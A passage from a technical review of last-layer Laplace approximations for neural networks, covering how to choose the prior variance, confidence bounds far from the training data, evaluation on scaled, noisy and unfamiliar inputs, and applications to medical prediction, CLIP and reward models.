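No term in the formula for $v$ can shrink as $\tau$ falls, so Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that raising the prior variance never raises a two-class network's confidence on any input. As the prior variance tends to zero, so does $v$, and the confidence approaches that of the MAP estimate. The formula makes it quick to try many prior variances because they all use the same eigendecomposition of $H$.

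The prior variance matters most in directions where the curvature is small. For example, two features might have MAP weights of 2 and 0. The curvature is 20 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, whose feature was almost never active in training. A familiar input has features (1.5, 0) and an unfamiliar one has features (1.5, 4), so both have a logit of 3.

| Prior variance | Confidence on the familiar input | Confidence on the unfamiliar input |
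|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAP estimate) | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.01 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 75.3% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 54.2% |
| Infinite | 95.0% | 53.0% |

Kristiadi and colleagues advise against making the prior variance as large as possible, because the network would become underconfident on familiar data. In real networks, ordinary test images also use some directions that the training data barely constrain, and all of $H$ is small if the network fits its training data closely.

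### How far confidence can fall

As the prior variance goes to infinity, $v$ approaches $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$ if $H$ is invertible, and the confidence falls toward a lower limit that depends on the input. If $H$ is not invertible and $\phi$ has a component in a direction of zero curvature, $v$ grows without bound and the confidence approaches one half.

A simpler bound uses only the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Since the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is $1/(\lambda_{\max}(H)+\tau)$, $v$ is at least $\|\phi\|^2/(\lambda_{\max}(H)+\tau)$. Letting $\tau$ go to zero shows that the size of the corrected logit at the floor is at most

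$$\frac{|\mu^\top\phi|}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\frac{\|\phi\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}}}.$$

This is an upper bound on the floor, which can be much lower. For the unfamiliar input in the table, the bound is 92.9% and the floor is 53.0%.

The formula that Kristiadi and colleagues print in Propositions 2.5 and A.4 is wrong in two ways. It multiplies by the eigenvalue instead of dividing by it, and it leaves the 1 outside the square root, so its denominator for the last layer is $1+\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\max}(H)\|\phi\|^2}$. For a single feature equal to 1, with a weight of 3, a curvature of 24 and an infinite prior variance, the confidence is 95.1%, but the printed formula would limit it to 68%.

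The floor also limits how much tuning the prior variance can lower confidence far from the data. In the two-feature worked example with a MAP weight of 2.82, confidence far from the data would still approach 99.93% even with an infinite prior variance, if the weights stayed fixed.

### Values that come from training

The weight decay used in training implies a prior precision $\tau$. If the training loss is an average over $N$ examples plus $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, then $\tau=N\alpha$. Eschenhagen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a weight decay of 0.0005. With 50,000 training images, that implies a precision of 25 and a prior variance of 0.04. Leaving out the factor $N$ would give a prior variance of 2,000.

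Matching the prior variance to the weight decay used in training is the only choice for which the centre and width of the Gaussian come from the same posterior. But Eschenhagen and colleagues say that it usually can't be used for a network that is already trained. Developers typically choose weight decay for the accuracy of a single prediction, which depends little on the width of the posterior. Downloaded networks may also come without their training settings.

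Another option is to maximise the marginal likelihood of the training labels. With the weights fixed, its Laplace approximation depends on $\tau$ through

$$-\frac{\tau}{2}\|\mu\|^2+\frac12\sum_i\log\frac{\tau}{\lambda_i+\tau}.$$

The first term favours a small precision and the second a large one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2}\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}.$$

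Each term in the sum is close to one if the data determine a direction well and close to zero if they do not, so the sum roughly counts the well-determined directions. The chosen prior variance is therefore the average squared weight per well-determined direction. In effect, the method assumes that the weights the data do not determine are about as large as the ones they do. In the example from the table, it gives a prior variance of 3.9 and a confidence of 65% on the unfamiliar input, without using any unfamiliar data.

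The formula also adapts to the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves a network's predictions unchanged, but the prior variance must be 100 times smaller to give the same uncertainty. The marginal likelihood accounts for this automatically, whereas a prior variance copied from another network may be far off.

Daxberger and colleagues consider maximising the marginal likelihood more principled than tuning on validation data, and their library does this by default. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) still describes it as a common alternative to using a validation set, though the marginal likelihood can't be computed exactly for deep networks. Weber and colleagues point out that maximising it takes less computation, but that tuning directly on a performance metric often gives better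 predictions. They compared the two approaches under four settings by fitting a small network to a noisy sine curve. With a last-layer Gaussian, tuning on the likelihood of the predictions did better every time, for example with a negative log-likelihood of 1.28 instead of 1.53. The results were mixed for Gaussians over the whole network, and a toy regression with tanh units is weak evidence about ReLU classifiers.

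After the prior is changed, the trained weights are also no longer exactly at the peak of the posterior. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026), which chooses the precision in this way for models of delayed effects, treats them as only an approximate peak. MacKay's original procedure instead refits the weights after each change of prior and repeats until both settle. Refitting a last layer is quick, but refitting under a weaker prior allows larger weights, which can cancel some of the reduction in confidence.

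A later variant updates the prior during training. Daxberger and colleagues found that it worked reliably only when the Gaussian covered all the network's weights, so the variant is a poor fit for the last-layer method.

### Tuning on familiar data

Ritter and colleagues chose the prior variance that maximized the log-likelihood of a validation set's labels. This favors accurate probabilities on familiar data, and it can partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the approximation, such as Kronecker factors that make the Gaussian too narrow. Kristiadi and colleagues object that validation data lie close to the training data. According to Daxberger and colleagues, models tuned this way tend to be overconfident on outliers.

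In the table, the familiar input has a confidence of 95.0% for every prior variance from 1 upwards, so validation examples like it can't help us choose between a prior variance that gives the unfamiliar input 75% confidence and one that gives it 53%.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) studies small sets of weights added to large pretrained models to adapt them. Its validation search starts from the prior precision that maximises the marginal likelihood, then adjusts it by gradient descent to improve the likelihood of the validation labels.

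Eschenhagen and colleagues instead tried up to 100 prior precisions between 0.0001 and 1,000, and took the smallest one for which the mean confidence on 2,000 validation images reached a threshold. They set this threshold slightly below the network's accuracy, at 0.98 for MNIST and 0.94 for CIFAR-10. They also set a threshold on the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, but found that the confidence threshold was sufficient.

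When many values suit the familiar data equally well, this rule picks the most cautious one. It needs no outliers, but someone has to choose the threshold, and no precision will meet that threshold if the network's confidence is already too low. Matching average confidence to accuracy doesn't ensure that individual predictions are calibrated. Eschenhagen and colleagues drew their validation images from the test set, which may have made their test results look slightly better.

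### Tuning on noise

Kristiadi and colleagues wanted high confidence on familiar data and low confidence on outliers. They therefore added a reward for uncertainty about images of uniform random noise. With $m$ validation examples $(x_i,t_i)$ and $m$ noise images $\tilde x_i$, the aim is to maximise

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(\log p(t_i\mid x_i,D)+0.25\;\mathrm{Ent}\big[p(y\mid\tilde x_i,D)\big]\Big).$$

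The entropy $\mathrm{Ent}$ is zero for a certain prediction and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally probable. (Their printed formula minimises the loss plus the entropy, which has the wrong sign. The text and the later version by Daxberger and colleagues make the intention clear.)

The effect of the 0.25 weight depends on the number of classes. Going from complete certainty on noise inputs to complete uncertainty improves the objective by 0.17 with two classes and by 0.58 with ten. With ten classes, that improvement could offset a drop of up to 44% in the typical probability of the correct validation label.

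Kristiadi and colleagues also suggest replacing the entropy term with the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform distribution, which penalises near-certain predictions much more. If a two-class model is 99.999% confident on a noise image, lowering its confidence to 50% would improve the objective by 1.27 with the cross-entropy term, compared with 0.17 with the entropy term.

This kind of tuning can make a network underconfident on familiar data. On a two-class version of MNIST, mean confidence on ordinary test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The correction doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. The lower confidence would match that accuracy only if the network misclassified about a fifth of these images.

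The objective also affects how to interpret low confidence on noise. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned on uniform noise and later tested on scaled-up noise of the same kind, so some of the low confidence in those tests came from the tuning rather than from the training data. Still, they tuned only the prior variance, which is a single number. The differences in uncertainty between inputs come from the features and the curvature.

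### A Gaussian without curvature

For the isotropic Gaussian they tested as a comparison, with the same variance $s^2$ in every direction, Kristiadi and colleagues tuned $s^2$ with the same objective. They print its mean as zero, but that would give every two-class prediction a probability of one half, so they presumably centred it on the MAP weights. The corrected logit is then

$$\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}s^2\|\phi\|^2}}.$$

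This Gaussian also keeps confidence below one far from the data, but its predictions near the data lack structure because it treats well-determined and undetermined weights alike. In the table's example, lowering confidence on the unfamiliar input to 75% requires $s^2=0.87$, which reduces confidence on the familiar input to 90.5%, compared with 95.0% for the Laplace approximation.

A Laplace approximation can also become almost isotropic. If the prior precision $\tau$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $H$, the covariance is close to $I/\tau$ and the data barely affect its shape. Comparing $\tau$ with these eigenvalues shows whether this has happened.

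### Calibration on ordinary test data

Kristiadi and colleagues also measured expected calibration error on ordinary test images, using the prior variances they had tuned with noise. The table gives their results in percent, averaged over ten trials.

| Dataset | MAP estimate | Last-layer Laplace | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.7 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
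| SVHN | 10.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

The last-layer method improved calibration on three of the four datasets, but it did no better than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and did worse on SVHN. Both methods adjust one number on held-out data, so better calibration on familiar images doesn't show that the Gaussian describes the uncertainty in the weights correctly.

The MNIST figures can't all be calibration errors in the usual sense, which weights each bin by its number of predictions. Calibration error can't exceed the error rate plus the difference between 100% and the mean confidence. After temperature scaling, mean confidence was 99.5%, so a calibration error of 11.4% would require an error rate of at least 10.9%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the error rate, so the MAP estimate, with a mean confidence of 99.2%, would then have a calibration error of at least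 10.1%, not 6.7%. The calculation may instead have given every bin the same weight. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

Results for networks trained with ACET, which penalises confidence on noise, suggest that the noise term influenced calibration on familiar data. For these networks, the last-layer method reduced calibration error only from 15.8 to 12.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.9 to 9.3 on SVHN, while temperature scaling reduced it to 3.7 and 2.3. An ACET network is already uncertain about noise, so widening the Gaussian improves the objective less. Some of the calibration improvement for ordinary networks may therefore have been a side effect of tuning on noise.

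## Testing confidence far from the data and near it

Anyone who fits a last-layer Laplace approximation should check it on scaled-up test inputs, scaled-up noise, and unfamiliar or corrupted inputs of ordinary size. The method usually passes the scaling tests, which resemble the situation in the theorem. But an image classifier is far more likely to receive inputs of ordinary size, and on those the method separates familiar from unfamiliar images only slightly better than the original network does.

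### Scaling up test inputs

The scaling test multiplies each test input by factors $\delta$ from 1 to about 10,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and plots the confidence of the MAP estimate and of the Laplace approximation against $\delta$. The tester has to switch off any code that clips or rescales individual inputs, because it would undo the multiplication. It helps to show the calculated limit of each input's confidence as $\delta$ grows on the same plot. If the closed formula's confidence settles at a different value, either the ray has not yet reached its final linear region or the code contains an error.

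The test can fail in several ways. Confidence may climb to 100%, which the theorem rules out for the two-class formula but not for sampled predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues saw this on ten-class MNIST when they averaged over 100 samples. Their mean confidence on noise images multiplied by 2,000 was 99.9%. Confidence may also level off below 100% but still be too high to trigger any safeguard, as in the worked example with a limit of 99.98%. Or it may be low everywhere, including at $\delta=1$, because the prior variance is too large.

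Measuring confidence at a single value of $\delta$ can mislead. In the worked example with a third feature, confidence rose from 93.6% to 99.1% before it fell towards its limit of 81%. Mean confidence can also mislead, since a mean of 75% could come from inputs that all have 75% confidence or from an even mix of 50% and 100%. Plotting a few quantiles across the test set distinguishes these cases.

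Kristiadi and colleagues ran this test on four two-class datasets, each containing the two classes that a network trained on the full dataset most often confused. For large $\delta$, the MAP estimate and temperature scaling were overconfident on all four. The last-layer method's confidence settled at a constant close to one half.

### Scaling up noise

A second test compared ordinary test images with 2,000 images of uniform noise whose pixel values had been multiplied by 100. The table gives mean confidence (MMC) and AUROC in percent, averaged over ten trials.

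| Two-class dataset | MAP: test images | MAP: noise | MAP: AUROC | Laplace: test images | Laplace: noise | Laplace: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 67.5 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 11.3 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 99.5 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 98.8 | 50.5 | 80.7 | 51.2 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 66.7 | 53.5 | 93.6 |

The MAP estimate fails badly. Its AUROC of 0.2% means that it gave almost every noise image higher confidence than almost every digit. With the Laplace approximation, real images nearly always receive higher confidence than noise, and on three of the four datasets the confidence on noise is within four percentage points of chance.

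But confidence on familiar images also fell by 18 to 28 points. This matters if an existing system rejects any prediction below 90% confidence. Two-class confidence is never below 50%, so a mean of 79.4% implies that at least 26% of the MNIST test images have a confidence of 90% or less. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives at least 58%. Anyone who adds the correction to such a system therefore has to choose a new threshold, for example one that 95% of familiar validation images pass. Because the AUROC values are high, such a threshold would still reject most of the noise.

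One trained network is not enough for this test, because on SVHN the MAP estimate's AUROC had a standard deviation of 42 points across trials. The uncorrected network separated the noise well in some trials and got most pairs wrong in others. Rounding can also distort AUROC. Temperature scaling cannot change a two-class ranking, yet it appeared to raise the AUROC on MNIST from 0.2% to 45.1%. It also raised mean confidence on the test images to 100.0%, so many confidences probably rounded to exactly one in floating point, and AUROC counts ties as half. Ranking inputs by the size of the corrected logit avoids this problem.

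Kristiadi and colleagues intend the test for problems with unbounded inputs. They tuned the prior variance on similar noise, so a stricter test would use a different kind of far-away input, such as scaled-up photographs.

### Unfamiliar images of ordinary size

The theorem doesn't cover a photograph of a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The photograph's pixels lie in the usual range, and nothing guarantees that the features the network computes from them will be unusual.

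A last-layer method depends on an input only through its features $\phi(x)$. If two images have the same features, their logits have the same mean and variance, so they receive the same confidence whatever the prior variance or the covariance. Any other detector that uses only those features also cannot distinguish the two images. Such pairs must exist because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which a ResNet-18 typically reduces to 512 features. Within one linear region the features are an affine function of the image, so at least 2,560 independent directions of change in the image leave every feature unchanged.

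The features of an unfamiliar image can fall where the training data determine the weights well. In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a last-layer regression method has this limitation, because a severely shifted input may land in a familiar part of the feature space and receive only a small correction.

Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features than familiar ones. Halving every feature halves the logit's mean but divides its variance by four. Suppose a familiar image has a logit with mean 6 and variance 8, and an unfamiliar one has features half as large. The MAP confidence is 99.8% for the familiar image and 95.3% for the unfamiliar one, while the Laplace confidence is 95.0% and 90.4%. Both drops come from the smaller mean. The posterior variance is also lower for the unfamiliar image, which keeps its Laplace confidence higher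 than it would be if the variance had stayed the same.

The correction improves AUROC only if it reverses the order of pairs that the MAP estimate ranks wrongly. If an unfamiliar image has a logit of 5 and a familiar one has a logit of 4 with variance 1, the unfamiliar image's variance must exceed 3 to reverse their order. Its variance can be that large when the image activates a combination of features that the training data leave unconstrained.

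In the multi-class experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, the last-layer method raised AUROC by 0.6 to 2.8 points on eight pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4%, which means about a seventh fewer image pairs were ranked in the wrong order. Temperature scaling alone reached 96.1%. On LSUN scene photographs, AUROC rose from 91.9% to 92.7%. The largest gain, from 89.2% to 92.0%, was for an MNIST network tested on handwritten letters. No method could separate digits from letters perfectly, since a handwritten O can look just like a zero.

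The drop in mean confidence on house numbers, from 62.5% to 45.9%, looks more impressive, but confidence also fell on the CIFAR-10 test images, from 97.1% to 92.8%. Reporting only the drop on house numbers would therefore exaggerate how much better the network had become at recognising unfamiliar images.

Kim and colleagues found similarly small gains in regression. Their method gives each prediction an interval whose width depends on two variances, one for the noise the network predicts in the answer and one from a last-layer Laplace approximation. A final step stretches or shrinks all intervals by the same factor so that about 90% of held-out examples fall inside. On eight real datasets, including house prices and the strength of concrete, adding the last-layer variance made the intervals 1.3% narrower on average and improved the interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses,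 by 1.1%. For the 20% of test points whose features were farthest from the training data, the score improved by 1.8%.

In a simulation with few training examples in one region, intervals there were 4.44 times as wide as in a dense region with the same noise. Adding the last-layer term should have raised this ratio, but it lowered it slightly, to 4.40. This is probably because the network's noise estimate was already large in the sparse region, so the additional variance made proportionally less difference there.

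### Corrupted inputs

Blurring an image or adding noise makes it harder to recognise but doesn't change its correct label, so corrupted images can test calibration as well as separation. The tester applies each corruption at several strengths and plots accuracy and mean confidence together. The method fails if accuracy drops much faster than confidence.

The plot needs to include the uncorrupted images. Suppose a network has 95% accuracy and 80% confidence on clean images, and 76% accuracy and 77% confidence on blurred ones. It looks well calibrated on the blurred images only because it was already underconfident on the clean ones. A last-layer Laplace approximation with a large prior variance could easily produce this result.

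The same kind of test works for language models if the tester corrupts the prompt. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic. Each prompt contains up to 32 solved examples of a rule $z=ax+by$ modulo $p$, and the model has to infer the rule and solve a new example. As they replaced more of the answers in the prompt with random numbers, accuracy fell smoothly and the epistemic uncertainty from a last-layer Laplace approximation rose. They measured this uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled predictions, so it is high when plausible weights give different predictions.

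However, epistemic uncertainty was hard to interpret because of how it changed with the number of examples in the prompt. As the prompt grew from a single example, accuracy improved steadily, but epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell. A low value can therefore mean that the sampled models all lack the same information and spread their predictions in the same way.

### Inputs that can grow without limit

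A pixel value typically has a standard deviation of about a quarter of its permitted range, so it can never be more than about four standard deviations from its mean. A calendar date has no such limit, so if the training data cover four years and the date has a standard deviation of about one year, a prediction for two decades later is about 20 standard deviations away. In such cases the scaling test should change only the coordinate that can grow and hold the others at realistic values.

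Physical quantities such as temperature have limits, but new observations can still fall outside the range of the training data. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* uses last-layer Laplace intervals for the effects of exposures such as temperature on health over the following days or months. In four simulated settings, adding the variation between separately trained networks brought the intervals closer to covering the true effect as often as they should, so the last-layer variance alone had been too small. At rare exposure levels, the learned curves tended to flatten, which understates a real effect. In data on daily deaths in Chicago, the model's intervals at rare cold temperatures were narrower than those of the comparable alternatives, but we can't tell whether this was justified because the true effect is unknown.

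Optimisation can also produce inputs far from the data, because an optimiser starts with a few evaluated points and may propose new ones far from all of them. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used a last-layer Laplace approximation to search for the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. The optimiser received only comparisons of which of two points was better, not the function's values. A parameter $\alpha$ set the balance between comparing the best point so far with other strong candidates ($\alpha=1$) and comparing it with the point where the model's uncertainty was greatest ($\alpha=0$). Over 38 runs in two dimensions, an equal mix needed the fewest comparisons, which suggests that the posterior variance helped guide the search to useful points.

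On the same two-dimensional problem, their method ended with a 44% lower error than an optimiser based on Gaussian processes. The two methods used different models and search rules, so this result doesn't show how much the Laplace approximation contributed.

### Predicting Alzheimer's disease years later

Hoffmann and Klein studied a case in which the test inputs are far from the training data in time. A patient has a few brain scans and severity scores from 2005 to 2008, and comes back for another scan many years later. The model has to use that scan and its date to predict whether the patient is cognitively normal, is mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease.

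Patients in the training data had about four observations each, too few to train a separate network for each patient. Hoffmann and Klein therefore built a meta-learner, a model that adapts to each patient without further training. One network uses each past scan and its score to propose a set of last-layer weights, and the model averages these proposals. A second network, a ReLU network, computes features from the new scan and its date. The model then applies the averaged weights to these features to compute class probabilities.

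Their theoretical argument extends the overconfidence theorem to this design. Fixing a patient's history also fixes the last-layer weights, leaving an ordinary ReLU network that takes a scan and a date as input. Their result for inputs in which only the date grows therefore still applies. The history affects only the slopes of the logits, which determine which class the network becomes confident in and how quickly it does so as the date increases.

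To counter this, they fit a last-layer Laplace approximation for each patient, which takes one or two seconds on a laptop processor. They describe the result in the abstract as guaranteed to be less overconfident, but they prove only that the version without the Gaussian is overconfident, and they show the improvement by experiment. The two-class theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues doesn't cover these predictions, which involve three or more classes and a finite number of samples.

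The prior also matters more here than in an ordinary classifier. With three classes, each past scan constrains at most two directions in weight space, so four scans constrain at most eight. Every other direction keeps its prior variance. Hoffmann and Klein chose that variance using a small share of the data from the later period, so their results benefit from some information about data far from the training set.

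In a simulation with artificial scans and ten severity classes, a model was trained on about a year of data and tested on the years before and after. Accuracy was 78% within the training period and 14% outside it, with or without the Laplace approximation. Outside the period, the approximation reduced expected calibration error from 0.64 to 0.39. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so it was at most 78% without the approximation and at most 53% with it. The Brier score improved from 1.44 to 1.15, which is still worse than the 0.90 a model would score by giving all ten classes the same probability.

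The table shows the results for real patients. The single-task model is the ReLU classifier described earlier, which ignores a patient's history. The last row shows the score for assigning equal probability to all three classes.

| Model | Calibration error, 2016–2022 | Calibration error, 2023–2025 | Brier score, 2016–2022 | Brier score, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
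| Single-task with Laplace | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Meta-learner | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Meta-learner with Laplace | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Equal probabilities | – | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Laplace approximation helped the single-task model considerably, though its probabilities were still worse than assigning every outcome the same probability. Using the patient's history helped more. For the meta-learner, the Laplace approximation lowered calibration error but left the Brier score almost unchanged. The calibration figures for 2023–2025 are unreliable because Hoffmann and Klein used 15 bins for only 11 observations.

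### Vision-language models

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. One network turns an image into a vector of features, another does the same for a caption, and a linear layer after each network projects the features into a shared space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity. It can do this without specific training on those classes, which is called zero-shot classification.

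Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, fitted a Laplace approximation to the two projection layers and left everything else fixed. They estimated the curvature with Kronecker factors from 327,000 image-caption pairs. The image vector then has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_g$ and total variance $s_g^2$ over its coordinates, and the caption vector has mean $\mu_h$ and total variance $s_h^2$. The average similarity is approximately

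$$\frac{\mu_g^\top\mu_h}{\sqrt{\|\mu_g\|^2+s_g^2}\,\sqrt{\|\mu_h\|^2+s_h^2}}.$$

Uncertainty about the image shrinks its similarity to every caption by the same factor, much like a temperature chosen separately for each image. Uncertainty about the captions can differ between classes, so it can change the predicted class. The method also calculates the variance of each similarity and applies the multi-class probit formula.

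Cosine similarity is never larger than one, so the logits are bounded and the overconfidence theorem doesn't apply. The benefit has to come from calibration on ordinary images. Baumann and colleagues tested seven datasets and found that the Laplace approximation had lower calibration error than plain CLIP or temperature scaling on all of them. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, the error was 5.2% for CLIP, 4.8% with temperature scaling and 1.8% with the Laplace approximation. On UCF101, a set of human actions, the figures were 11.5%, 3.6% and 3.6%.

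Both corrections were tuned on ImageNet photographs, so the comparison tests how well each one carries over to other images. The advantage over temperature scaling didn't extend to the log-likelihood of the correct labels, where the two methods were almost equal and each did better on some datasets. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on six datasets and rose from 59.8% to 61.4% on UCF101.

The correction adds less than 5% to the running time. It can work for a model whose training data are private. When Baumann and colleagues estimated the curvature from a different public collection of captioned images, calibration error hardly changed on most datasets. On SUN397, a dataset of scene images, the error rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, which is higher than with temperature scaling.

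### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score responses. The probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. With a linear last layer, this is two-class logistic regression on the difference in features, and the variance of the logit is

$$\big(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)\big)^\top\Sigma\,\big(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)\big).$$

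If both responses activate the same unfamiliar feature equally, it cancels out. The model can then be confident about the comparison even when both scores are very uncertain.

Cercola and colleagues used this variance to decide which comparisons to request, since human labels are expensive. Their reward model was based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the Gaussian covered about 512 weights in its last layer. They used another reward model in place of human judges. After 1,400 comparisons, the ordinary method of choosing pairs at random predicted 56.1% of preferences correctly, averaged over three runs. The Bayesian versions reached 57.7% to 59.7%. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, accuracy was 54.9% for random pairs and 58.7% to 63.5% for the Bayesian versions.

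These results are weak evidence that the variance itself was useful. The best result with 3,500 comparisons came from $\alpha=1$, which uses a sample from the posterior to pick the first response but ignores the variance when picking the second. Cercola and colleagues attribute this to the model needing less exploration once it has more data. But random selection did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, so chance differences between runs may be as large as some of the reported gains. They didn't measure whether the predicted preference probabilities were calibrated. They trained about 6 million weights in the last two layers of the network, but the Gaussian left out the uncertainty in nearly all of them.

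## What fixing the earlier layers leaves out

At the same prior variance, a Gaussian over all of a network's weights gives every input at least as much uncertainty as a Gaussian over the last layer alone. Tuning the last layer's prior variance can make up the difference in the amount of uncertainty, but it can't always put that uncertainty on the right inputs. A last-layer Gaussian covers different ways of combining the features the network computes, but not the other features it could have learned. Even a Gaussian over all the weights doesn't bring confidence down to chance level far from the data.

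### The theorem for all layers

When every weight is uncertain, the logit is no longer linear in the weights, so Kristiadi and colleagues linearise the network around the MAP estimate. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to all $p$ weights. The logit then has mean $f(x)$ and variance $g(x)^\top\Sigma\,g(x)$, where $\Sigma$ is now $p\times p$.

Far along a ray, the network stays in one linear region, where $f(x)=\beta^\top x+c$. Both the slope vector $\beta$, which has one entry for each of the $n$ inputs, and the offset $c$ depend on the weights. Let $J$ be the $n\times p$ matrix of derivatives of $\beta$ with respect to the weights. The gradient at $\delta x$ is $\delta J^\top x$ plus a constant, so the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow linearly. The corrected logit approaches

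$$\frac{|\beta^\top x|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,x^\top J\Sigma J^\top x}}\;\le\;\frac{\|\beta\|}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $s_{\min}(J)$ is the smallest singular value of $J$. The theorem requires at least as many weights as inputs.

The proof assumes that all $n$ singular values of $J$ are positive. If $J$ has rank below $n$, then $s_{\min}(J)=0$ and the bound on the confidence is one, which is trivial. In a fully connected network the assumption holds whenever at least one active first-layer unit influences the logit, because changing that unit's incoming weights can move $\beta$ in any direction. It can fail in a convolutional network. If every unit that takes a certain pixel as input is inactive in the region, no small change in the weights makes the logit depend on that pixel, and the corresponding row of $J$ is zero.

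The confidence still has a limit below one in this case. The last-layer part of $g(x)$ is $\phi(x)$, so the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\|\phi(x)\|^2$, while the mean $w^\top\phi(x)$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|\phi(x)\|$ in size. The corrected logit therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

whatever the rank of $J$. This is the last-layer bound with the covariance of the whole network. At the same prior it is never lower than the last-layer bound, because the largest eigenvalue of the full curvature matrix is at least as large as that of its last-layer block. But the whole-network confidence itself is never higher, so comparing the two bounds would rank the methods the wrong way round.

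The variance still grows only quadratically in $\delta$, as it does when only the last layer is uncertain, so the confidence levels off at a value that may not be close to chance. In their later paper on infinite features, Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to the network's finite number of ReLU features. Making more layers uncertain doesn't change that number.

### Why the last layer never has more variance

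Suppose both methods use the same prior precision $\tau$ and the exact Gauss-Newton curvature. Let $\psi$ contain all the weights before the last layer, and split the precision matrix of the whole-network Gaussian into blocks:

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\B^\top&C\end{pmatrix}.$$

Block $A$ belongs to the last-layer weights $w$, block $C$ to $\psi$, and block $B$ links the two. Last-layer Laplace uses the covariance $A^{-1}$. In a Gaussian, this is the covariance of $w$ given $\psi$, so fixing the earlier layers amounts to conditioning on them.

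The law of total variance splits the variance of the linearised logit $\ell$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid\psi)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\ell\mid\psi]\big).$$

Once $\psi$ is fixed, only $w$ varies, so the first part is the last-layer variance $\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi$. The second part is a variance and can't be negative, so the whole-network variance is at least as large as the last-layer variance at every input. Both methods have the same mean logit, so with two classes the whole-network confidence is never higher than the last-layer confidence.

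We can also write out the missing part. If $g_\psi$ is the gradient with respect to the earlier weights, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\ell\mid\psi]\big)=r^\top\big(C-B^\top A^{-1}B\big)^{-1}r,\qquad r=g_\psi-B^\top A^{-1}\phi.$$

When an earlier weight changes, a compensating change in the last layer improves the fit to the training data. The vector $r$ measures how much the logit at $x$ still changes after that compensation. Fixing the earlier layers leaves out no uncertainty about the logit at inputs where the last layer compensates completely. It leaves out the most where a change in the earlier weights has little effect on the outputs for the training examples but a large effect on the logit at $x$.

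Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) prove a related result in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*: a Gaussian over any subset of the weights underestimates the whole-network variance, and the shortfall never grows as the subset expands. Their theorem concerns an idealised average over inputs from the training distribution. The argument above applies to each input separately, so it also covers inputs far from the data.

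Whole-network variance can be smaller than last-layer variance if the whole-network method approximates the curvature. Suppose two last-layer features both equal 1 on every training input, with a total curvature of 100 and a prior precision of 1. For an input where one feature is 1 and the other is 0, the exact last-layer variance is 0.50. A diagonal approximation ignores the link between the two weights and gives 0.01. A diagonal Gaussian over the whole network also includes variance from the earlier layers, but that could easily be too small to make up the difference.

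A Gaussian that includes the earlier layers still doesn't capture how predictions differ between peaks of the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg consider these differences the source of the strongest uncertainty estimates.

### Uncertainty about which features to compute

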